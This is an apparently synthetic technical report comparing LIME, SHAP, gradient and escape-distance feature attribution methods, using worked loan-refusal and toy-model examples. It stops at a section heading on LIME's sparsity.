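# How well LIME, SHAP, simple feature importance and gradients recover the features a prediction depends on

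## What it means to recover the relevant features

A local explanation method scores each feature of a single input for its part in a model's prediction. People use these methods in credit scoring, medicine and other fields where the model is too complicated to read directly. LIME, SHAP, gradients and simple feature importance are four such methods.

Suppose a bank's model estimates the probability that a loan applicant will repay from a list of facts about her (income, age, number of open accounts, months since the last late payment). The estimate is low, the bank refuses the loan, and she wants to know which facts the refusal depended on. Her list of facts is the target point, $x_0$. People outside the bank can't inspect the model $f$. They can only submit a list of facts, real or invented, and see the resulting estimate. *RbX* (Lemhadri, Li and Hastie, 2022) works under this restriction,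 which it calls query access, and also uses a refused borrower as its motivating case. An explanation is a list of $d$ scores, one for each fact.

Different methods often produce different lists of relevant features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical orderings. Some of that disagreement is error, and some arises because the methods measure different things.

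### Explaining the model and explaining the data

At least three questions hide behind the word "important":

1. Which features does the model use?
2. Which features carry information about the real outcome (whether the applicant would in fact repay)?
3. Which features improve the model's accuracy?

*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) defines irrelevance separately for each question and constructs small cases in which the answers differ. Suppose two features $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal in the data, and the outcome equals both. The model $f = x_2$ does not use $x_1$, though $x_1$ alone would predict the outcome perfectly. The model $f = \tfrac{1}{2}x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_2$ gives the same predictions on every real case but uses both features. Two queries with invented inputs show that it uses $x_1$: $f(0,0)=0$ and $f(2,0)=1$. A feature can also improve a model's accuracy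 without adding information. If the outcome is $x_1^2$ and the second feature is $x_2 = x_1^2$, then $x_2$ adds no information to $x_1$, but a linear model without $x_2$ predicts badly because it cannot square $x_1$.

Suppressor variables help a model predict the outcome without being statistically associated with it themselves. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which $x_2$ is noise, independent of the outcome $y$, and $x_1 = y - x_2$. The best linear model is $x_1 + x_2$, which adds the noise back and recovers $y$ exactly. LIME, SHAP and gradients all give the noise feature a nonzero score in such cases. Haufe and colleagues consider this a flaw, since a doctor or loan officer who sees the score will conclude that the feature is related to the outcome.

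They also doubt that "using a feature" is a clear idea here. Suppose $y=5$ and $x_2=2$, so that $x_1=3$ and the model outputs 5. If the noise $x_2$ rose to 4 in the real world, $x_1$ would fall to 1 and the output would still be 5. In that sense the model does not respond to $x_2$. But someone with query access can submit the pair $(3,4)$ and get 7. In the sense of the first question, a model uses a feature if changing that feature while holding the others fixed can change the output, so this model uses $x_2$. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) treats a score on a suppressor such as $x_2$ as a false positive, but that score is correct for someone asking what the model uses.

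Which features count as relevant depends on whether the reader wants to understand the model or the data. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two versions of Shapley values, the quantity SHAP approximates. The first credits only features the model uses, and the second also credits features correlated with them. The second version gave importance to body mass index in a model of five-year mortality that did not take body mass index as an input. On a logistic regression of loan defaults, Chen and colleagues ranked each applicant's features by score and set them, in that order, to the average applicant's values. Predicted risk fell much faster when the ranking came from the first version. In a simulated gene study, where 40 genes out of 1,000 determined the response to a drug, the second version found more of the 40.

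A biologist looking for genes has reason to want the data explained, while an applicant refused a loan wants to understand the bank's model. Haufe and colleagues' warning still applies to the applicant, because following the explanation may raise her score without making her more likely to repay. This report's comparison of LIME, SHAP, gradients and simple feature importance concerns only the model. Lemhadri and colleagues call this subject "local prediction importance" to distinguish it from feature selection (choosing inputs when building a model) and from importance measures that track accuracy.

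### Sparsity and detection power

Lemhadri and colleagues ask that an explanation have *sparsity* and *detection power*. Sparsity means that a feature the model does not use anywhere gets a score of zero. Detection power means that every relevant feature gets a nonzero score. A feature is relevant, roughly, if the prediction depends on it at or near the target point.

They loosely compare the pair to the two ways of judging a statistical test. If the null hypothesis is "the model does not depend on this feature", then a nonzero score on an unused feature is a false positive, and detection power corresponds to the test's power, its ability to detect a real effect. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) treats the use of attribution scores as an actual hypothesis test. A user sees only the scores and must decide whether the output is sensitive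 to a feature near the target point. The paper measures success by specificity (how reliably the user accepts a true null hypothesis) and sensitivity (how reliably the user rejects a false one), each taken over the worst model in the class.

Neither property is worth much alone. Consider

$$f(x) = 2x_1 - 3x_2 + 0\cdot x_3 .$$

The explanation $(0,0,0)$ satisfies sparsity, since the unused $x_3$ gets zero, but it misses both features that matter. The explanation $(1,1,1)$ has full detection power but contains a false discovery, $x_3$. Both can be written down without querying the model. The gradient, $(2,-3,0)$, satisfies both properties, and Lemhadri and colleagues note that a simple finite-difference gradient always does so on a linear model of this kind. Satisfying both becomes difficult when the model is nonlinear.

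Sparsity, the easier property to define, means that an unused feature must get zero attribution. Chen and colleagues call this the Dummy axiom, and it is also part of the "sensitivity" axiom for integrated gradients (a method that adds up gradients along a path). A feature with zero attribution may still be used, because positive and negative contributions can cancel in both Shapley values and integrated gradients, as Raskutti and colleagues point out.

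Detection power has no equally exact definition because "locally relevant" is partly a matter of judgement, as Lemhadri and colleagues acknowledge. A nonzero derivative at the target point is enough to make a feature relevant, but it isn't necessary. For example, both derivatives of $f = x_1 x_2$ are zero at $(0,0)$, and changing either feature alone leaves the output at 0, but changing both to 1 raises it to 1. Whether this makes the features locally relevant is a judgement, so every test of detection power needs to state its own rule for which features are relevant.

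*Local sparsity* is a stronger version of sparsity that matters for models that use different features for different inputs. It requires a score of zero for any feature the model does not use near the target point, even if the model uses that feature elsewhere. For example, if a bank's model uses business turnover only for self-employed applicants, local sparsity requires turnover to score zero for a salaried applicant, while ordinary sparsity allows a nonzero score.

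Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, use a model with the same structure. It outputs $x_1+x_2$ when $x_6$ is zero or negative and $x_3+x_4$ when $x_6$ is positive, and it never uses $x_5$. At a target point with $x_6=-0.5$, sparsity requires zero attribution only for $x_5$, while local sparsity also requires it for $x_3$ and $x_4$. A small change in $x_6$ doesn't affect the output at this point, but raising it above zero switches the formula to $x_3+x_4$. Amoukou and Brunel leave $x_6$ out of the scoring.

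### Counting hits

Testing whether a method recovers the relevant features requires a model whose relevant features are already known. Training a network on data generated from a known formula does not guarantee this, because the network can predict the data perfectly while relying on features other than the intended ones (*AttributionLab*, 2023). If an explanation then disagrees with the formula, the explanation may be wrong, or the network may be using different features from the formula.

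It is safer to determine the relevant features from the model itself. Carmichael and Scheirer (2021), in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, generate models as explicit expressions, for instance $x_1 + e^{x_4} + \log(x_1x_4) + x_4/x_1$, with $x_2$ and $x_3$ as unused dummy features. Lemhadri and colleagues reused four simulated problems from *Learning to Explain* (2018) but replaced its dense neural network with models that had access only to the intended features.

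Let $M$ be the true number of relevant features. The *recovery rate* is the number of relevant features among the $M$ features with the largest absolute scores, divided by $M$. Lemhadri and colleagues break ties at random and never select a feature with a score of zero.

Suppose the model is $f = 5x_1+3x_2+2x_3$, with three more features that it ignores, so $M=3$. Four invented explanations:

| Explanation | Scores for $x_1,\dots,x_6$ | Features picked | Recovery rate | Average share of score per unused feature |
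|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0, 0, 0 | $x_1,x_2,x_3$ | 3/3 | 0% |
| B | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | $x_1,x_2,x_3$ | 3/3 | 7.7% |
| C | 0.5, 0.3, 0, 0, 0, 0 | $x_1,x_2$ | 2/3 | 0% |
| D | 0.5, 0.3, 0.05, 0.1, 0, 0 | $x_1,x_2,x_4$ | 2/3 | 3.5% |

A and B both have a perfect recovery rate, but B violates sparsity by giving small scores to three unused features. These scores don't affect the recovery rate, which counts only the top three features in the ranking. An applicant reading explanation B would see six reasons for her refusal, three of them false. C and D also have the same recovery rate, although C only omits a relevant feature while D also puts an unused one in its place.

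The last column shows one remedy. Amoukou and Brunel divide each absolute score by the total for that input and report the average share that goes to unimportant features, alongside the number of hits. *Learning to Explain* used the median rank of the relevant features instead, which needs no cutoff. But this measure doesn't detect D's mistake, because D ranks the relevant features 1, 2 and 4, and their median is 2, the same as for a perfect ordering.

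Because of the rule about zeros, an explanation that gives every feature zero recovers nothing, while one that gives every feature the same nonzero score recovers $M/d$ of the relevant features on average, by chance. With ten features, as in Lemhadri and colleagues' simulations, that is 20% when two are relevant and 50% when five are, so a recovery rate of 50% may be no better than guessing.

### Smooth and nonsmooth models

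The difficulty of finding the relevant features depends a good deal on the shape of the model. The output of a *smooth* model changes gradually and has a derivative everywhere. The standard example is the logistic curve, $f(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, which rises from 0 to 1. Its slope is never exactly zero, but it falls from 0.25 at $x=0$ to about 0.00005 at $x=10$.

A *nonsmooth* model has jumps or kinks. A decision tree sorts inputs by a series of yes-or-no thresholds and gives the same prediction to every input that ends in the same leaf. The user guide for the software library scikit-learn, *Decision Trees*, describes tree predictions as "neither smooth nor continuous, but piecewise constant approximations", meaning that they are flat within each region of the input space and jump between regions. A nearest-neighbour predictor is usually piecewise constant too. It averages the outcomes of, say,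 the five training examples closest to the input, so its output changes only when another example replaces one of the five. If the outcomes are all 0 or 1, the output can take only six values.

In a piecewise constant model, whether a feature matters near a point depends on how far "near" extends. Suppose a tree refuses everyone with an income below 40,000, and an applicant earns 39,000. The derivative with respect to income is zero. Raskutti and colleagues call a feature locally irrelevant if it makes no difference within some neighbourhood of the target point, however small. Income meets that definition here, because nothing changes between 38,500 and 39,500, and so does every other feature at almost every point of every tree. Yet the applicant would have got the loan if she earned 1,000 more. A useful test on such models therefore has to look beyond the immediate neighbourhood of the target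 point. Lemhadri and colleagues let the user set the distance in terms of the predictions, for example by counting as "close" every input that the bank would also refuse.

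## How gradients and simple feature importance score features

Gradient attribution scores a feature by how fast the prediction changes when the feature moves slightly. Simple feature importance scores a feature by how far it has to move before the prediction changes by an amount the user cares about. Both methods change one feature at a time and hold the others fixed. This makes it easy to prove that an unused feature gets no score, but both methods can miss features that matter only in combination.

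### The partial derivative as a score

The gradient of a model at the target point lists its partial derivatives, one for each feature:

$$\nabla f(x_0) = \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}(x_0), \dots, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_d}(x_0)\right).$$

Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, proposed the gradient as an explanation of a single classification, with $f$ as the model's probability for one of two classes. The sign of each entry in the gradient shows whether a small increase in the feature raises or lowers the probability, and its absolute value shows how quickly. The scores can differ a lot between target points. One of their models used counts of 142 molecular substructures to predict whether a chemical causes mutations. Substructures called epoxides generally make molecules mutagenic, but chemists already knew that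 they do not have this effect in steroids. The derivative for epoxides was positive for almost all the non-steroids that contained them and just below zero for almost all the steroids that did.

Rankings normally use the absolute value of the derivative, since a slope of −3 is as strong as a slope of 3. A common variant, input times gradient, multiplies each derivative by the feature's own value. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, relate it to how practitioners debug a linear model's prediction by multiplying coefficients by feature values. For $f = 2x_1 - 3x_2$ at the point $(10, 1)$, the derivatives are $(2, -3)$ and the products are $(20, -3)$, so multiplying by the input changes the top-ranked feature from $x_2$ to $x_1$.

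The product doesn't depend on units. If the bank records income in thousands, the derivative becomes 1,000 times larger and the value 1,000 times smaller. But a feature whose value is zero always gets a product of zero. An applicant with no late payments would get a zero for "late payments" even if a single late payment would cause the bank to reject her. The plain derivative is safer for finding relevant features, as long as the features share a scale, and Lemhadri and colleagues use it in their comparison.

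### Backpropagation and Parzen windows

Backpropagation applies the chain rule backwards through a neural network and computes all $d$ derivatives in a single pass. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes these derivatives as the coefficients of a linear approximation to the network near the target point. The refused loan applicant can't use backpropagation because it requires access to the network's internals.

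Backpropagation gives an unused feature a score of zero, except occasionally at a kink. Many networks use $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which has a kink at $z=0$. Its derivative is undefined there, and software often sets it to 0. With that convention, backpropagation returns −1 at $x=0$ for the expression $\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(-x) - x$, even though the expression equals zero for every $x$.

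Some classifiers return only a label and have no useful derivative. For these, Baehrens and colleagues build a smooth imitation of the classifier and differentiate that. They ask the classifier to label a sample of points $x_1,\dots,x_n$, then estimate the probability of the positive class at any $x$ as a weighted average of the labels $y_i$ (1 for positive, 0 for negative). Nearby points get more weight:

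$$\hat p(x) = \sum_i w_i\, y_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{-\|x-x_i\|^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_k e^{-\|x-x_k\|^2/2\sigma^2}}.$$

This is a Parzen-window estimate with window width $\sigma$, which is chosen so that the estimate disagrees with the original model as rarely as possible. On images of handwritten digits, the two disagreed on 2% of the test examples.

Even a very accurate imitation loses sparsity. Differentiating $\hat p$ with respect to feature $j$ and rearranging gives

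$$\frac{\partial \hat p}{\partial x_j} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_i w_i\,\bigl(y_i - \hat p(x)\bigr)\,x_{ij},$$

where $x_{ij}$ is the value of feature $j$ at sample point $i$. The sum is the weighted covariance between the labels and feature $j$ among the points near $x$. It is zero only if the two happen to be uncorrelated there, whether or not the classifier uses the feature.

Suppose a classifier outputs 1 when $x_1$ is positive and ignores $x_2$. The sample contains two points, $(1, 0.5)$ with label 1 and $(-1, -0.5)$ with label 0, and $\sigma=1$. At the origin both points have weight ½, and the formula gives 0.5 for $x_1$ and 0.25 for $x_2$. Adding the mirror-image points $(1,-0.5)$ and $(-1,0.5)$ would reduce the score of $x_2$ to zero, but a random sample almost never balances exactly. When a used and an unused feature are correlated in the data, a larger sample doesn't help.

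The Parzen estimate can give features nonzero scores where the classifier is flat. Baehrens and colleagues recommend wider windows at these points, so that the average includes examples from the other side of the decision boundary.

### The finite-difference estimator

Lemhadri and colleagues estimate the gradient from queries alone. Write $e_j$ for the vector with 1 in position $j$ and 0 everywhere else. Their estimator has three steps:

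1. Draw a random shift $z$, with an independent Gaussian value of standard deviation 0.01 for each feature, and set $v = x_0 + z$.
2. For each feature $j$, query the model at $v + 0.1e_j$ and at $v - 0.1e_j$, and divide the difference between the two outputs by 0.2.
3. Repeat with new shifts until there are ten estimates for each feature, and average them.

As a formula, with $v_1,\dots,v_{10}$ for the shifted points,

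$$g_j = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{m=1}^{10}\frac{f(v_m + 0.1e_j) - f(v_m - 0.1e_j)}{0.2}.$$

Stepping in both directions (a central difference) makes the estimate more accurate on curved functions. For $f = x^2$ at $x=1$, where the true slope is 2, the central difference without jitter is $(1.21 - 0.81)/0.2 = 2$. A single step upwards gives $(1.21-1)/0.1 = 2.1$.

The random shifts, or jitter, smooth the estimate near jumps. Suppose the output jumps from 0 to 1 at exactly 0.1 above a feature's target value. About half of the shifted pairs straddle the jump and give 5, while the rest give 0, so the average is around 2.5. Without jitter, the result would be 0 or 5, depending on whether the output at the jump itself is 0 or 1. Sarpong and Commey state the general fact behind this, which is that averaging a model's gradient over Gaussian noise gives the exact gradient of a blurred version of the model.

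To prove sparsity, suppose the model does not use feature $j$. Then $f(v + 0.1e_j) = f(v - 0.1e_j)$, because the two inputs differ only in feature $j$. All ten differences are therefore zero, and so is their average, whatever the step size or the amount of jitter.

The two queries in each pair have to share the same shift. Otherwise they would also differ slightly in the features the model uses, and the unused feature would get a small nonzero score. Features that the model uses only far from the target point also score zero, because all the queries lie within roughly 0.1 of that point, so the estimator also satisfies local sparsity at that scale.

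Each shifted point requires two queries per feature, so ten points and $d$ features require $2 \times 10 \times d = 20d$ queries. Explaining one prediction of a model with ten features therefore takes 200 queries.

### Simple feature importance

"Feature importance" often means permutation importance, which measures how much accuracy a model loses when one feature's values are shuffled across a dataset. For tree models, it can also mean how much the splits on a feature improve the fit. Here, *simple feature importance* means only Lemhadri and colleagues' ranking of features by escape distance.

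The user first decides which predictions count as close to the one at the target point. If the prediction is 13 and the user regards anything from 10 to 20 as close, the *closeness region* $E$ is the set of all inputs whose predictions lie between 10 and 20. The *escape distance* of feature $j$ is the smallest change in that feature alone that takes the input out of the region:

$$S_j = \inf\{\alpha > 0 : x_0 + \alpha e_j \notin E \ \text{ or } \ x_0 - \alpha e_j \notin E\}.$$

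A bisection search finds the escape distance. Suppose the applicant earns 30,000, the region contains every application that the bank refuses, and the bank would approve her at 46,000 with everything else unchanged. The search tries the midpoint, 38,000, and the bank approves. It then tries 34,000 (refused), 36,000 (refused), 37,000 (approved) and 36,500 (refused). After these five queries, the boundary lies between 36,500 and 37,000, so the escape distance is about 6,750. Each further query halves the remaining gap.

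Bisection finds a boundary, but not always the nearest one. If the output leaves the region at a distance of 1, returns at 2 and leaves again at 5, a search that starts with an upper limit of 8 will try 4, find the output inside the region, and end up at 5. Someone also has to choose the upper limit, and if the output at that distance is inside the region, the search finds no boundary.

The feature with the smallest escape distance ranks first. To put the distances on a common scale, Lemhadri and colleagues divide each by the feature's standard deviation. If incomes have a standard deviation of 20,000, the distance of 6,750 becomes 0.34. If the number of accounts has a standard deviation of 4, closing two accounts is a distance of 0.5, so the number of accounts ranks below income.

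The method gives sparsity because features the model doesn't use get an infinite distance, which counts as no importance. If the model doesn't use feature $j$, then $f(x_0 + \alpha e_j) = f(x_0)$ for every $\alpha$, positive or negative. Changing that feature alone never moves the input out of the region, so the set of escaping distances is empty and $S_j = \infty$.

With 20 halvings in each direction and one query to check each upper limit, the search needs at most $42d$ queries, about twice as many as the gradient estimator. It needs only two queries for an unused feature, because both limits lie inside the region.

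When the region contains every input with the same decision, the escape distance is the smallest change in one feature that flips the decision. It is then a restricted kind of counterfactual explanation, a description of what to change to get a different outcome. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues, 2020) defines the smallest change confined to a set of features $S$ that alters the predicted class. This equals the escape distance when $S$ contains one feature.

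Hsieh and colleagues ranked the pixels of an image with each method and measured how small a change to the top-ranked pixels could flip the classification. On photographs from the ImageNet dataset, plain gradients scored 45.5 (lower is better), against 56.1 for a random ranking and 60.0 for SHAP. They suspect that gradients do well because they don't need a reference value for "removed" pixels. A more direct reason is that the model is roughly linear near the target point, so the change in a feature needed to flip the classification is roughly the gap to the boundary divided by the size of the derivative. On an exactly linear model, ranking features by the size of the derivative gives the same order as ranking them by the change needed, smallest first.

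Some changes that would flip a prediction are impossible in practice. For example, a search along the age axis may find that the bank would approve the applicant if she were 140. Lemhadri and colleagues suggest setting the distance to infinity when the path to the flip has to pass through implausible inputs. Sparsity still holds after this change, but a feature's only finite distance may become infinite.

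### What the two methods miss

Gradients and simple feature importance can disagree completely on nonlinear models. In the examples below, a prediction counts as close if it is within 0.5 of the prediction at the target point.

| Model | Target point | Partial derivatives | Escape distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1x_2$ | $(0,0)$ | $0,\ 0$ | $\infty,\ \infty$ |
| $\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-2)$ | $(0,0)$ | $0,\ 0$ | $2.5,\ 2.5$ |
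| $\min(x_1,x_2)$ | $(1,3)$ | $1,\ 0$ | $0.5,\ 2.5$ |
| $0.4\sin(x_1)+x_2$ | $(0,0)$ | $0.4,\ 1$ | $\infty,\ 0.5$ |

The gradient depends only on the immediate surroundings of the target point. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the ReLU model in the table. The output is flat at the origin, so both derivatives are zero, even though raising $x_1$ to 2.1 changes the output. Simple feature importance gives both features a finite distance because it searches as far as the closeness region extends.

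Lemhadri and colleagues conclude that simple feature importance has better detection power than a gradient. That is often true, but the sine model is an exception. Changing $x_1$ alone can move the prediction by at most 0.4, which is too little to leave the region, so simple feature importance gives $x_1$ an infinite distance even though its derivative is nonzero. This is a miss under the rule that a nonzero derivative makes a feature relevant, though a user who considers changes below 0.5 unimportant may be happy with it.

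Both methods fail on $f = x_1x_2$ at the origin. Both derivatives are zero there, and changing one feature alone never changes the output, so both escape distances are infinite. Moving both features together to about 0.71 raises the output to 0.5, the edge of the closeness region, and that point is only one unit from the origin. The region has four arms that extend infinitely along the axes, so a search along the axes never leaves it. Lemhadri and colleagues designed their main method, RbX, for this situation, and it gives both features a distance of about 1.4.

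Unlike the exact gradient, the jittered estimator gives both features nonzero scores here. For this model, the central difference for $x_1$ at a shifted point is exactly $v_2$, the shifted value of the other feature. Each estimated score is therefore an average of ten random shifts, with a standard deviation of about 0.003, so the scores are tiny and their order is random. If the model also had eight unused features, those would score exactly zero, and a recovery rate that counts any nonzero score would count both relevant features as found.

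Baehrens and colleagues suggest using second derivatives when the gradient is zero. The matrix of second derivatives of $x_1x_2$ is $\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$, and its leading eigenvector has equal weight on both features. The method therefore identifies both features for the product, but not for the ReLU model, whose second derivatives are also zero at the origin.

A continuous feature almost never sits exactly at such a point, but yes-or-no features often do. If a bank approves only applicants who have both a guarantor and a permanent job, an applicant with neither can't change the decision by gaining only one, so both features have infinite escape distances. Lemhadri and colleagues found the same for every feature of a refused applicant in a small credit-scoring tree.

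### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients to deal with flat regions. The user chooses a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. The method averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the target point and multiplies the average by the distance travelled in each feature:

$$\text{IG}_j = (x_{0,j} - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\bigl(x' + \alpha(x_0 - x')\bigr)\,d\alpha.$$

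In practice, a sum of gradients approximates the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradients were usually enough to come within 5% of it, and *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark on tabular data, uses 50. If the model can only be queried and each derivative takes two queries, 50 gradients take $100d$ queries for $d$ features. Using a single gradient, taken at the target point, and a baseline of all zeros gives input times gradient.

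An unused feature has a zero derivative everywhere on the line, so integrated gradients satisfies sparsity. It also satisfies *completeness*, meaning that the scores add up to $f(x_0) - f(x')$. For example, the one-feature model $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$ rises from 0 to 1 between $x=0$ and $x=1$ and then stays flat, so its gradient at $x=2$ is zero. On the line from a baseline of 0 to $x=2$, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so integrated gradients gives a score of $2 \times \tfrac12 = 1$, the whole change in the output.

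Whether integrated gradients detects a feature depends on the baseline. For $x_1x_2$ at the origin, a baseline of $(1,1)$ gives each feature a score of −½. A baseline of $(1,0)$ gives both features zero, because the line from the baseline to the origin then runs along an axis where the output never changes. Pramanik and colleagues show the same problem in the ReLU model. On the line from a baseline of $(-1,-1)$ to the origin, $x_1+x_2$ never reaches 2, so every gradient is zero.

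A feature can also get no credit even when the output changes along the line. For $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at $(1,3)$ with a baseline of $(0,0)$, $x_1$ is the smaller value along the whole line, so it receives the full score of 1 and $x_2$ receives 0. Sundararajan and colleagues give this example and consider it somewhat subjective whether $x_2$ deserves a share. The feature $x_2$ does matter to someone who wants to know what the prediction depends on near the target point, because lowering it below 1 lowers the output.

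Integrated gradients can also give weight to features that don't matter at the target point, because it adds up gradients along the whole line to that point. *WOMBAT* (2026) tests explanations on networks that detect known patterns of atoms in molecules. In one case, integrated gradients gave a carbon atom outside the pattern a higher score than some atoms inside it. Partway along the line, near the network's decision threshold, scaling up that atom's representation briefly increased the network's activation, and the method added those gradients to the atom's score. This can happen under sparsity but not under local sparsity.

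Completeness requires a continuous model. On a decision tree or a nearest-neighbour predictor, the derivative is zero everywhere on the line except at the jumps, where it doesn't exist. Integrated gradients computed from exact derivatives then gives every feature a score of zero, even when the predictions at the two ends of the line differ.

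## How LIME scores features

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) queries the model at thousands of random inputs, fits a linear model to the outputs, and uses the coefficients as scores. Because it changes many features at once, it can detect some combinations that gradients and simple feature importance miss. But its scores depend on which inputs are drawn, so two runs on the same prediction give slightly different numbers, and features that the model ignores rarely score exactly zero.

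### The objective and the algorithm

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, explain a prediction with a surrogate, a simple model $g$ that imitates $f$ near the target point. They look for the $g$ that minimizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \pi_i\,\bigl(f(x_i) - g(z_i)\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g).$$

The sum measures how badly $g$ approximates $f$ on $N$ random inputs $x_1,\dots,x_N$. The weight $\pi_i$ is smaller for inputs further from the target point. The surrogate's only input is $z_i$, a simplified description of $x_i$ made of zeros and ones. For text, each entry of $z_i$ records whether a word from the original document is still in $x_i$. The term $\Omega(g)$ penalizes complicated surrogates. Ribeiro and colleagues use linear surrogates and make the penalty infinite if more than $K$ coefficients are nonzero, where the user chooses $K$.

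The algorithm has six steps:

1. Perturb the target point at random to create $N$ inputs.
2. Query the model at each one.
3. Give each input the weight $\pi_i = e^{-D_i^2/\sigma^2}$, where $D_i$ is its distance from the target point and $\sigma$ is the kernel width (also called the bandwidth).
4. Select $K$ features. Finding the best $K$ exactly is too slow, so Ribeiro and colleagues use the lasso, a regression method that brings in features gradually as its penalty loosens.
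5. Fit a linear model to the selected features by weighted least squares.
6. Read off the coefficients as scores. Features that were left out in step 4 get zero.

LIME queries the model $N$ times, regardless of the number of features. With $N = 5{,}000$, Ribeiro and colleagues explained random forests of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop. The finite-difference gradient takes 200 queries for a model with ten features.

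### What the Python package does by default

Most people run LIME through a Python package whose defaults differ from the 2016 algorithm. The LIME documentation lists the settings for tabular data, and the source file *lime tabular* shows how they interact.

By default, the package cuts each numerical feature into four bins at the quartiles of the training data. It then creates 5,000 samples, the first of which is the target point. For every other sample, it treats each feature independently, picking a bin at random with probabilities that match the training data (about a quarter each) and then picking a value inside that bin. The surrogate's inputs are 1 for each feature that landed in the target point's bin and 0 for the others.

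By default, LIME does not centre these samples on the target point. An applicant with a very low income and one with a very high income get samples from the same distribution. Lemhadri and colleagues, however, describe LIME as sampling from a density centred on the target point. The package's `sample_around_instance` option is off by default and has no effect unless the user also turns discretization off.

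The weights do little to make up for this. The default kernel width is $0.75\sqrt{d}$ for $d$ features, and the source code computes the weight as $e^{-D^2/2\sigma^2}$, with an extra factor of 2 compared with the 2016 formula. With binned features, $D^2$ is just the number $m$ of features outside the target point's bin, so

$$\pi = e^{-m/(1.125\,d)}.$$

A sample that differs from the target point in every feature ($m=d$) has a weight of $e^{-0.89} \approx 0.41$ whatever $d$ is, so even the most distant samples count 41% as much as the target point. With ten features, the samples that share the target point's bin for a given feature make up 25% of all samples and only 26.7% of the total weight. A default LIME explanation is therefore closer to a summary of the model over the whole dataset than to a local one.

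Published papers give different formulas for the default kernel width. Garreau and von Luxburg's *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) gives $0.75d$, and their follow-up, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), gives $\sqrt{0.75d}$. With ten features ($d = 10$), these formulas give widths of 7.5 and 2.7, while the width in the source code is 2.4.

The default $K$ is 10. If $K$ is six or less, the package uses forward selection, which adds features to the surrogate one at a time. For a larger $K$, it fits all the features and keeps the $K$ with the largest product of coefficient and target value. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) calls the lasso procedure the package's default, but the documentation lists it only as an option. The final fit is a ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on the squared coefficients. *Looking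 Deeper into Tabular LIME* gives the penalty size as 1. With ten features and 5,000 samples, this penalty shrinks the scores by about 0.2%.

Turning discretization off changes the meaning of the scores:

| | Discretization on (default) | Discretization off |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | Bins, drawn by training frequency | Normal distribution around the training mean, or around the target point if the user asks |
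| What the surrogate sees | 1 inside the target point's bin, 0 outside | The feature's value in standard deviations |
| Distance | Depends on how many features left their bin | Euclidean distance, in standard deviations |
| Score | Difference in output between inside and outside the bin | Change in output per standard deviation |

Without discretization, the scores for a linear model are the model's slopes per standard deviation, slightly shrunk by the ridge penalty. For a curved model, they approach an average of the slopes over the weighted samples. With ten features, the weighting moves the centre of those samples only 15% of the way from the training mean to the target point, so they are still mostly far from it. If an applicant's income is two standard deviations below the mean, the weighted samples centre on an income 0.3 standard deviations below the mean. Turning on `sample_around_instance`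 moves the centre to the applicant's own income.

Discretization also affects feature selection. When $K$ is above six, the package selects features by the product of coefficient and target value. With discretization, every target value is coded as 1, so the product is just the coefficient. Without discretization, the product is zero for any feature exactly at its training mean, so the package may drop a feature with a large slope. Input times gradient has a similar problem.

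### What the scores approach with unlimited samples

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* proves that the default coefficients approach fixed values as the number of samples grows, and derives a formula for them. If the surrogate keeps all the features, the formula can be rearranged as

$$\beta_j = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\pi f(x)\mid z_j=1]}{\mathbb{E}[\pi\mid z_j=1]} \;-\; \frac{\mathbb{E}[\pi f(x)\mid z_j=0]}{\mathbb{E}[\pi\mid z_j=0]}.$$

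The first fraction is the weighted average prediction over samples in which feature $j$ is in the target point's bin. The second is the same average over samples in which it is outside that bin. The score is the first average minus the second. For example, a score of −0.2 for income means predictions are on average 0.2 lower for incomes in the applicant's bin than for other incomes, while the other features vary at random.

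Gradients and simple feature importance both failed for the applicant whose bank requires a guarantor and a permanent job, and who has neither. Suppose the bank's model has ten features. Among LIME's samples without a guarantor, the model's average output (1 for approval) is 0. Among those with a guarantor, it equals the weighted share who also have a permanent job. If half the training applicants have a permanent job, this share is about 0.48, so both features score −0.48.

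LIME does much worse on the product $x_1x_2$ at the origin, the other case where both methods failed. Increasing $x_1$ raises the output when $x_2$ is positive and lowers it when $x_2$ is negative, and the two effects nearly cancel. With ten standard normal features, the scores approach about 0.003 as the number of samples grows, while the random error in a 5,000-sample run is around 0.03.

### Whether LIME satisfies sparsity

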